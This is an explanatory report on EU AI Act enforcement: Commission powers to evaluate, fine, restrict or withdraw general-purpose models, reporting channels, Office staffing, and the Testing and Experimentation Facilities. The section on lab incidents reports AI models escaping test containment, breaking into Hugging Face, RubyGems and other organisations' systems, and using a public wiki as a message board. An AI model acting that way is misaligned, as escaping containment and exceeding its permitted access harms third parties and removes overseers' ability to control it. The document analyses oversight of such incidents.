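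Under the 12-month look-back, the Commission must take a recent contract into account, but the contract does not automatically exclude the expert. For example, the Commission could appoint the best available specialist in network intrusion, who did paid work for one of the company's competitors eight months ago, if it were satisfied that the work did not affect their independence.

The company can submit reasoned objections to an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert's security is inadequate, or if the company's objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not qualify. The high standard for objections makes it difficult for a company to delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another.

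### Changes, withdrawal and emergency orders

The experts in the imagined case find that the model breaks into realistic test networks in a third of attempts. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU;
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern";
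- restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

The first item does not include Article 55, so the Commission cannot use it to request better testing when it thinks a company's testing was poor. It can fine the company for the poor testing, or it can evaluate the model itself and request safeguards if it finds a serious concern. The Commission can use the third item without an evaluation, as long as it considers the measure necessary and appropriate.

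Although the Act calls these measures requests, a company that ignores one can be fined. In a structured dialogue, the company in the example might offer to block intrusion attempts and check the identity of customers who want to use the model for security work. The Commission can make this offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the company breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it has closed.

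Withdrawal and recall work best for a model that runs on its provider's computers, because the provider can switch off access. They would be much less effective for a model whose weights anyone can download, because copies already downloaded would still work.

An evaluation may take months, and a dangerous model could cause harm in the meantime. The European Commission's implementing regulation therefore allows interim measures, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find that, on first examination (prima facie), the company appears to have broken the law. A model that is dangerous for reasons its provider could not have discovered might not meet this condition.

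The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. This gives it a reason to delay proceedings in a dangerous case. A company might also challenge the order in court. Articles 90 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so the company could argue that the Commission has used a procedural regulation to give itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to request that a company restrict or withdraw a model.

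### The fine

*Article 101* of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, did not carry out a requested measure, or refused access for an evaluation. In the imagined case, the Commission could argue that the provider was negligent because a careful company would have tested the model with better tools.

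The most the Commission can impose is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. If T is the turnover in euros, the ceiling is:

max(15,000,000, 0.03 × T)

The two amounts are equal when T is 15,000,000 ÷ 0.03, or €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Ceiling | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
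| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

The rule can therefore be harsher on small companies relative to their size. For a large company, the maximum fine is about 11 days' revenue. Losing access to the EU market for a few months could cost it more, so the possibility of a withdrawal may deter it more than the fine.

The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and must be proportionate. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the company has made under Article 93 or a code of practice.

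Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time. Its reply is limited to 50 pages, not counting supporting evidence. Three weeks is short for a technical dispute, especially if the company wants to repeat the experts' tests.

The company can see the Commission's file once it has received the findings. It gets every document cited in the findings, with business secrets redacted. Normally, only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, named in advance by the company, can read the whole file unredacted, and they may not show it to the company. The internal documents of the Commission and the Scientific Panel remain confidential, so the company cannot find out how panel members argued about the alert.

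The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues or recurs, the five years start when the infringement ends. They restart each time the Commission requests information or access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings, but the period cannot run beyond ten years from the original starting date. Time spent in the Court of Justice does not count.

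If the company gave a misleading answer on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until 1 March 2032 to fine it. If the Commission opened proceedings on 1 September 2028, the deadline would move to 1 September 2033. Further steps could extend it to 1 March 2037 at the latest. After a decision becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect the fine.

### What changed after the consultation

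The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The draft gave companies at least 14 days to reply to preliminary findings, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's summary. The final version allows 21 days.

Uuk, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, supported the broad access to models, the power to switch off logging and the interim measures. All three are in the final text. The Commission did not adopt most of the institute's seven other requests.

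| Request | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Stricter rules on experts' ties to AI companies | Partly adopted: experts must declare their interests, and the Commission may dismiss them |
| Interim measures that clearly cover models already on sale, and that remain available after proceedings open | Not adopted |
| Confidentiality for downstream providers that complain | No specific rule |
| Grounds and maximum amounts for periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies | None, although the rules on time limits mention such payments |
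| Public summaries of evaluations, and a way for outside groups to submit evidence | Not adopted |
| Evaluation periods that match the complexity and risk of the model | No minimum; the Commission decides |
| Access to versions of a model without safeguards | Not mentioned by name, but the general wording can cover them |

The institute's proposal on experts was looser than the final rules at first but stricter in the long run. Because few candidates are qualified, it would have let people move straight from an AI company to evaluating models until August 2028. After that, a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months would have excluded an expert automatically. Experts would also have had to wait 12 months after an evaluation before joining a provider. The final regulation has no waiting period, so an expert could write a mild report about a company and take a job there soon afterwards.

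If the AI Office evaluates a model and finds nothing wrong, the regulation does not require it to tell anyone outside the case what it tested. Without that information, other researchers could not judge whether the tests were good enough.

### Models that are not on the market

Companies often use a model internally before they release it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. If the company in the example had finished a stronger successor that only its own engineers used, it is uncertain whether the Office could demand access to it.

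*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues more cautiously that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. The legal text supports Andrš's wording.

Article 92 applies to general-purpose AI models. The Act's definition of these models, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On a literal reading, the Office cannot demand access to a model that is still in training. This reading is compatible with the duty to test before release, because the Office can check afterwards whether the company did the tests.

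The rules are harder to apply to a finished model that employees use in their daily work. Recital 97, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, and the exemption for internal use does not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

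Pistillo, of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, finds further support in the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". This argument is fairly strong if the company's engineers in Dublin use the successor through an internal coding tool. It is weaker if only engineers in California use it, although the Act also covers some systems whose output is used in the EU.

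The company could reply that it uses the successor for AI research, since the Act exempts models and systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly. A model that also helps the legal department, for instance, would have more than one purpose. He considers the whole question open and notes that a California law, Senate Bill 53, explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

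Much of the case for covering internal models rests on a recital, which is its main weakness. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot extend it beyond its articles, and the articles on general-purpose models refer to placing them on the market. The Commission therefore has a reasonable case for inspecting a systemic-risk model that staff in the EU use for ordinary work, but a much weaker one for a model that only a research team outside the EU has used.

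The Office can still learn something about unreleased models from a company's Model Report. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the code, the report must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ from the current ones, and how the model is used in developing other models. This gives the Office some warning about a successor but no opportunity to test it.

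### Older models

Models released before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027, so the Office's powers over them are limited for now. The Commission cannot yet fine a provider for failing to document or evaluate one of them as the Act requires.

The AI Office might still try to evaluate an older model because of systemic risk. It could argue that the later date gives providers more time to comply but does not prevent the Office from investigating a danger. This argument would be hard to reconcile with the European Commission's statement in its FAQ (2025) that the Act will apply to these models from August 2027.

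The extra time covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were all released before the cut-off date. When the code appeared in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter named these three as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the gap is becoming less important in practice.

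The code also lets a company skip the outside evaluation of a new model if it is similar enough to a safe reference model. A model released before the safety chapter was published can serve as the reference even if it never went through the full assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A company could therefore release a new model without independent tests even if the older model never had any.

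## The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Between 2 August and early December 2026, the AI Office used its new powers mainly to ask questions. It sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers in August. It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

The Commission has not announced any evaluation of a model under Article 92, any proceedings that could lead to a fine, or any order to change or withdraw a model. It could have started an evaluation without announcing it, but the only enforcement actions mentioned in its account from 25 November, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, are requests for information.

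### The reporting channels

Just before enforcement began, the Office set up three channels for people and companies to report suspected breaches. The marketing news site PPC Land compares them.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that only the Office supervises | No |
| Downstream providers' channel | Companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | No |
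| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a company the Office supervises | Harmful practices and other violations | Yes |

Anyone using the complaints tool must describe the suspected breach in detail and name the country where it happened. The Office may pass the complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees.

To complain, a downstream provider has to sign a form and email it to the Office. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but the accused provider can see the file when it defends itself. A start-up that complains about its only supplier should therefore expect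 the supplier to find out. The Commission keeps the personal data in the file for ten years after closing the file.

The whistleblower tool has a secure inbox, so the Office can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. The tool could be the most useful of the three channels for serious safety problems, because a company's engineers usually know about an incident before anyone else.

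None of the channels suits an outsider who thinks a provider has handled a dangerous model carelessly. If a model broke into a hospital's servers during a test, the hospital could not use the complaints tool, which excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. It would not be a downstream provider unless it had built something on the model, and its staff would probably have no professional connection to the provider. The hospital could still write to the Office, but not through a dedicated channel.

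### The August information requests

The Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Some news sites give the date as 29 August, which cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, citing Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology.

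More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

The Office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. It wanted to know:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI;
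- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The question about outside evaluators may be especially useful, because the Office can now compare how much access companies give them. The Office could use the answers to set a minimum level of access, which the code of practice lacks.

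Virkkunen did not name the recipients. When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately. Virkkunen said some providers had not received a request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports that the requests went mainly to companies without informal contact with the Office.

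This fits the Commission's guidelines. Under them, as Christoph notes, companies that have signed the code of practice can expect more trust, and the others can expect more requests. A small office has good reason to save its formal letters for companies that do not talk to it. But a company can talk to the Office regularly without having its models under control. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code and were in close contact with the Commission, and their agents still broke into outside systems.

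The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a simple request, but it needs a binding decision before it can fine a company for not answering. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission can send another request if a company ignores the first, and the company then risks a fine for not responding.

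Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, but concludes from the requests that the Office now expects companies to have worked out whether their models carry systemic risk, written their documentation and appointed a representative in the EU. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the requests as a necessary first step but wrote that they were "not enough to enforce the AI Act".

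### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Office faced its first serious test before its enforcement powers took effect. According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment in July, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

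Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

A Commission official gave a different account on 31 July, telling reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of the incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned news article. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act. Benifei was therefore probably wrong about the Office, although the public and most members of the Parliament may well have first read about the break-in on OpenAI's blog.

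Even so, the Office knew about the break-in only because OpenAI told it, and OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. On 5 September, the company publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when. The date matters because Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites a news report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks.

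On 11 September, researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report on the incident. Soares writes that the AI Act required one. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. To punish the omission, it may have to argue that the breach continued after that date.

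#### The September warning

Regnier addressed the incidents at a press briefing on the day the RubyGems attack became public. He told providers to fix their own problems and said that the Commission could evaluate models and demand that companies reduce risks. "In extreme cases and where necessary," he added, it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models." Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall when discussing actual incidents.

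Regnier was describing powers the Commission already had, and it has not announced any use of them since. A recall would also do little about this problem, because the models broke out while their developers were testing them, and the developers could continue testing even if no European customer could use the models.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also respond that it had fixed the fault or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they might require, such as limits on a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem. That would deal with the cause more directly, but the Commission would have to evaluate a model before it could request such safeguards.

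A few days after Regnier's briefing, reporters asked the Commission about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down AI development. A spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

#### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October, Virkkunen attended a special meeting of the Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission, the experts discussed loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor what models are doing, and AI that helps improve itself.

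Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made public the Commission's investigation of the two companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, as Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has not announced formal proceedings against either company, so "investigation" is a loose term here.

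The European Commission confirmed the requests in November. It had asked both companies about:

- every instance in which a model had breached containment, meaning the technical barriers around a test;
- whether any of these incidents had affected the EU;
- what they had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions. The Commission did not say when it sent them. It may have sent more than one round, because Uuk was still reporting the questioning as news on 24 November. The Commission's account does not mention Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

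The first question is the most valuable. The RubyGems attack showed that the Office could not assume it knew about every incident, and a company that leaves one out of its answer now risks a fine. The Graz wiki incident, for example, clearly affected the EU.

About twelve weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in and the news of the formal requests. Part of the delay was because the Office had no powers until August and first tried to get the documents without using them. Twelve weeks is still a long time in a field where companies release new models every few months. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, as saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Voss also considers the Commission's working methods unsuited to such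 a fast-moving technology.

#### Does the Act cover these tests?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a company's own tests. The lawyers Constantin cites believe the research exemption puts testing outside the Office's powers. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

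The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Benifei also thinks the Office has the legal powers it needs.

The Commission's case is stronger for models that are already on sale. Stan identifies one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in as Sol, an OpenAI flagship. If Sol was available in the EU at the time, OpenAI could hardly argue that the Act did not yet apply to the model, but the company could still claim that the test was exempt research.

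The Office can put off this dispute by asking a company how it manages the risks of the models it sells, since the answer will usually cover the company's tests as well. If the Office fined a company for what happened during a test, the company could appeal, and the Court of Justice would then have to decide how far the Act reaches.

### Staff and money

In late July, a Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI Safety unit and 34 in the Regulation and Compliance unit (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Stan put the safety unit at 36 the same week. The news agency Agence Europe had reported in June that 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety, and a *New York Times* article in September gave a figure of about 40. The differences are too small to show whether the unit is growing.

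The two units together have 72 people, half of the Office. Not all of them supervise models, since the Office has many other tasks. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Even if all 72 people in the two units did this work, the Office would need 88 more, or about 22 a year for four years. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the two units, the units would have 110 staff.

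Pour Demain's figure is a judgement about future work. Nobody can yet check it against experience because the Office has not carried out a contested evaluation, so it is hard to say how many people one takes. The slow response to the Hugging Face break-in could reflect too few staff, but it could also reflect legal caution or a preference for dialogue.

The Commission also pays outside specialists. In 2025, it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It is unclear how much of this money could pay for testing a particular model in an enforcement case. Scientific Panel members can also help, but they have other jobs.

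Virkkunen responded to doubts about the Office's capacity by pointing to the support it had from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. She also noted that, from August, companies would have to comply with requests for information and access. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen.

The EU is therefore already testing some of the most advanced models, but not through the Office's power to demand access. The AI Act does not allow ENISA to compel a company to open its models, and Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos. ENISA's work resembles that of an AI safety institute in this respect. ENISA specialises in cybersecurity, so it can help judge whether a model could break into a network but is less suited to judging whether one could help make a pathogen.

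Touzet wants the Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few companies that develop the most capable models. The August requests only partly followed this approach, because most recipients had to answer questions about copyright. Those questions probably take less time to handle, since an official can see within minutes whether a company has published a summary of its training data. Specialists need much longer to evaluate a model's ability to attack a network.

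Benifei told Soares that the Commission must give the Office political backing as well as resources and technical expertise. More staff would not help much if the Commission were unwilling to act on what they found.

### Objections to enforcement

The US government objects to the EU's enforcement of its digital rules against American companies. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported in July. Most leading AI developers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar reaction.

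The US government also opposes international rules for AI because it believes they would hold back innovation. According to Uuk's summary, Virkkunen replied with the Commission's usual argument about trust and said the EU would keep enforcing its rules. Trump has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax", so the two sides also disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Of the companies, Meta has resisted the most, refusing to sign the code of practice in 2025 and arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned that the new powers could add to tension between the Commission and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

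But the industry is divided. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, criticised Europe for its "silence" after the Hugging Face break-in. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call to slow down, which makes it harder for their companies to argue that the risks do not justify supervision. The companies can still object to a particular request or fine.

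American pressure could influence the Commission even if the Commission never openly drops a case. According to the *New York Times* article that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of the economic and geopolitical harm to the EU if other countries did not follow. Information requests carry little political risk, but a fine or a withdrawal could start a trade dispute.

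Before enforcement began, SaferAI and other organisations wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet said the organisations wanted to make this point before the first decisions instead of criticising them afterwards. She expects the first three to six months, ending by early February 2027, to set the tone for years.

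## How the Testing and Experimentation Facilities work for a developer

The Testing and Experimentation Facilities are for AI products that already work in the laboratory. Companies use the facilities voluntarily, and hospitals, universities and research institutes run the tests.

Each TEF is a network of organisations that share one EU grant. TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, which reproduces the European Commission's answers to questions from applicants, describes two kinds of site. A node is a main centre that offers on-site and remote testing. A satellite is a smaller site, such as a test farm, that adds different real-world conditions. The Commission planned about six nodes each for health, farming and manufacturing and four for cities, with at most one node per sector in any country.

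Small companies find it hard to arrange realistic tests alone. The triage company from the earlier example has no emergency department, and without the grant a hospital would have little reason to lend staff and patient records to a start-up whose product may never reach the market.

### The four facilities

The four TEFs launched in Copenhagen on 27 June 2023. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's launch announcement, *Europe launches massive AI test facilities*, gives a total of 128 partners.

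| Facility | Coordinator | Network | Examples of what companies test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEF-Health | Charité university hospital, Berlin | 52 partners in nine countries | Diagnostic software, surgical robots, exoskeletons |
| agrifoodTEF | Fondazione Bruno Kessler, Trento | 34 partners in nine countries | Weeding robots, drones, livestock monitoring |
| AI-MATTERS | CEA-List, Grenoble | Research centres and production lines in several countries | Factory robots, flexible production systems |
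| CitCom.ai | Technical University of Denmark | 33 partners in 11 countries at launch | Traffic management, energy and public services |

**TEF-Health** offers the most varied services. TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026), a brochure for companies in Belgium, sorts them into six groups:

- supplying medical datasets or checking their quality;
- evaluating AI models on data or in simulations;
- advice on regulation;
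- tests in controlled settings, such as a movement laboratory;
- tests in a working hospital without patients;
- clinical studies with patients.

A company can rent a simulated operating room in Lyon, or watch nurses use its product in a 1,600-square-metre training centre in Berlin. But many of the services in the catalogue, such as DNA sequencing and help with business models, do not test AI.

**agrifoodTEF** covers arable and livestock farming, horticulture, vineyards, orchards and food processing. Its catalogue has more than 200 services, according to the European Commission. Its partners include the Flemish research institute ILVO, Wageningen University in the Netherlands and Josephinum Research in Austria.

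**AI-MATTERS** lets manufacturers of robots and industrial software run trials on production lines or in similar conditions. *TEF* (Barbieri, 2025), a notice for companies looking for partners, describes AI-MATTERS services as free for start-ups and small and medium-sized companies.

**CitCom.ai** uses parts of cities as test sites. In November 2024, CoordinaTEF's *Networking the Networks* (2024) counted 15 sites with 29 testing zones, 13 data platforms and five local digital twins, which are computer models of a city that developers can use for simulations. In Valencia, for example, companies can try out systems for managing traffic and green corridors.

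The services were designed before most companies had products built on large language models. The European Commission (2026) is therefore upgrading the facilities to test generative AI. The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, a TEF-Health partner, already offers to validate language models for clinical use, a service that would suit the triage tool.

A TEF tests only what developers bring to it, does not publish ratings, and cannot keep a product off the market. The launch announcement called the TEFs a "safety filter" between new technology and the public and compared them to Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests cars. The comparison is misleading because Euro NCAP publishes a rating for each car it tests, even when the rating is bad.

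#### CoordinaTEF

CoordinaTEF is a separate EU project that links the four facilities. It started on 11 October 2024, according to Trust-IT, one of its partners. It identifies problems the facilities share and tries to stop them from duplicating work, as Adra's *CoordinaTEF* explains. Its helpdesk can direct a company to the right site.

CoordinaTEF, which began 21 months after the facilities' grants, has not merged the facilities into one service. The EDIH Network, which connects the EU's regional advice centres for digital technology, reports that each provider still sets its own prices and signs its own contracts. A company with a delivery robot for both hospitals and city streets may therefore have to deal with two facilities separately.

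Some organisations belong to several TEFs, which can make this easier. LNE, the French national measurement and testing laboratory, coordinates the French partners in the health, farming and city facilities.

### Money and oversight

The EU's Digital Europe Programme pays half of the cost. The Commission set aside €30 million each for health, farming and manufacturing, and €20 million for cities. Together with an equal amount from other sources, this makes:

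2 × (30 + 30 + 30 + 20) = €220 million

Each of the first three facilities therefore has a total budget of €60 million, and CitCom.ai has €40 million. The European Commission now puts the combined total at over €220 million.

The other half can come from national or regional governments, the partners' own funds or other EU programmes. Portugal's part of TEF-Health, for instance, uses money from the EU's recovery fund. The EU can therefore pay more than half in total, as long as no two programmes cover the same cost.

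The Commission expected to give each node about €5 million over the life of the project. Matching funds would bring that to about €10 million over five years, or €2 million a year, for staff, equipment and software. The grant does not cover buildings, and the budget would be too small for a node to build a test hospital. The facilities mostly upgrade and connect existing sites.

The grants run from January 2023 to December 2027, although the launch announcement described the facilities as permanent. Applicants had to explain how the facilities would continue without EU money, and the Commission allows them to make a profit after the grant ends. A start-up cannot count on a discount for a test in 2028. Charging full prices would help the facilities survive but could drive away the small companies they were set up to help.

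The Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office, oversees the TEFs. The department's robotics and AI unit refined the concept in workshops in 2021, according to the EDIH Network. The Commission periodically reviews the projects and can audit them, while national governments check how the partners spend the national share of the funding. Neither the Commission nor the national governments choose which products the facilities test.

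### Technology readiness levels

The TEFs use technology readiness levels (TRLs) to decide whether a product is ready for them. NASA developed the original scale in the 1970s for space technology. The definitions below follow *TEF-Health Call #3* (2026), an invitation to companies from Health Data Hub, the French public body that gives researchers access to health data.

| Level | Meaning | The triage tool at this level |
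|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | From basic principles to an experimental proof of concept | The developers show that a language model can extract symptoms from a nurse's notes |
| 4 | Validation in the laboratory | The tool ranks old cases on the company's own computers |
| 5 | Validation in a relevant environment | It ranks realistic cases in a hospital's data format |
| 6 | Demonstration in a relevant environment | Nurses use it in a simulated emergency department |
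| 7 | Demonstration of a prototype in an operational environment | A prototype runs in a working emergency department |
| 8 | Complete and qualified system | The finished tool has passed its tests |
| 9 | Approved system in series production | Hospitals buy it and use it routinely |

The facilities serve levels 6 to 8 because a company at this stage has a working product but few or no customers, and realistic tests are expensive. CoordinaTEF calls this stage the "valley of death". Below level 6, a company can still learn a lot in a laboratory, and other programmes fund that work. At level 9, buyers mainly need to know whether the product suits them, and the regional advice centres in the EDIH Network help them try it before they invest.

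In practice, the lower limit is flexible. TEF-Health's main call for applications requires level 6, but the French call accepted level 5 and a Portuguese one level 4. In all three, companies assess their own level. The facilities have a reason to be flexible, since an early test can reveal a basic fault before the company has spent much money. But a company that comes too early may spend expensive hospital time on problems it could have found without testing there. Speakers at a 2026 EDIH Network webinar said that judging when a company is ready is a central challenge.

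The scale measures how far a product has been developed, not how well it works. A triage tool could reach level 7 and still rank one heart attack in ten as minor. The scale also fits machines better than software that changes often. If the company replaces the language model inside a finished tool, it may have to repeat tests it already passed.

### One company's route through TEF-Health

Suppose the triage company is Belgian, has 25 employees and is owned by its founders, who are all EU citizens. Its tool has reached level 6, and the company wants to know whether the tool ranks patients as experienced nurses do and whether it works with a hospital's software.

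**Application.** The company registers on TEF-Health's online platform and fills in a one-page form. It has to submit a separate application for each product.

**Eligibility.** To receive a discount, the company must meet the conditions in TEF-Health's main call:

- It is a small or medium-sized company.
- It is established in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and nobody outside these countries owns shares in it.
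- It has received no more than €300,000 in state aid over the previous three financial years.
- Its product is at level 6 or above.

The EU's *Annex I SME Definition* sets the size limit at fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The triage company easily qualifies. The ownership rule is more likely to be a problem for start-ups, because one American investor could disqualify them from the discount. Companies that do not qualify may still buy services at full price.

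**Scoring.** Experts score the application from 1 to 7 on six criteria. They cannot give a 4, so they must rate each answer above or below expectations. The total is the weighted average of the scores. The scores below are invented, but the weights come from the call.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and a feasible timeline | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Unmet medical need | 0.10 | 6 | 0.60 |
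| Soundness of the technology | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Fit with the services on offer | 0.25 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Likely increase in readiness level | 0.20 | 6 | 1.20 |
| Budget and finances | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **5.80** |

The two criteria about what TEF-Health can do for the product make up 45% of the total. No criterion covers how much harm the product could cause if it failed, so the facility does not give priority to the riskiest products. A safety regulator would test those first, but TEF-Health's approach makes sense for a service that helps companies reach the market.

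**Matching.** TEF-Health expects the evaluation to take 45 working days. It then shows all eligible applications and their scores to selected service providers, who choose the companies they want to work with. The main call has no pass mark, although the Portuguese call required a score of at least 5. A high score does not guarantee a test, because a hospital with no free staff can turn the company down.

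In this example, two Belgian providers are interested. CETIC, an IT research centre, offers to test the software. HUmani, a network of five hospitals, offers to connect it to a hospital's computer system and have clinical and IT experts evaluate it.

The company signs a separate contract with each provider. Each contract sets the price, the work and who owns the results. TEF-Health states that companies keep the intellectual property they bring and whatever they create during testing. It also promises not to pass on their data without explicit consent.

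**Test.** A sensible first test would use past cases that the developers have never seen. Experienced nurses agree on the right order for the patients, and CETIC compares the tool's ranking with theirs. The most important figure is how often the tool ranks an urgent patient too low:

under-triage rate = urgent patients ranked too low ÷ all urgent patients

If the tool ranks 12 of 200 urgent patients too low, the measured rate is 6%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%. With 2,000 urgent cases and the same rate, the range would be about 5% to 7%. This is one reason access to large medical datasets can be worth more to a company than the test itself. Health Data Hub's catalogue, for example, includes a database of emergency care.

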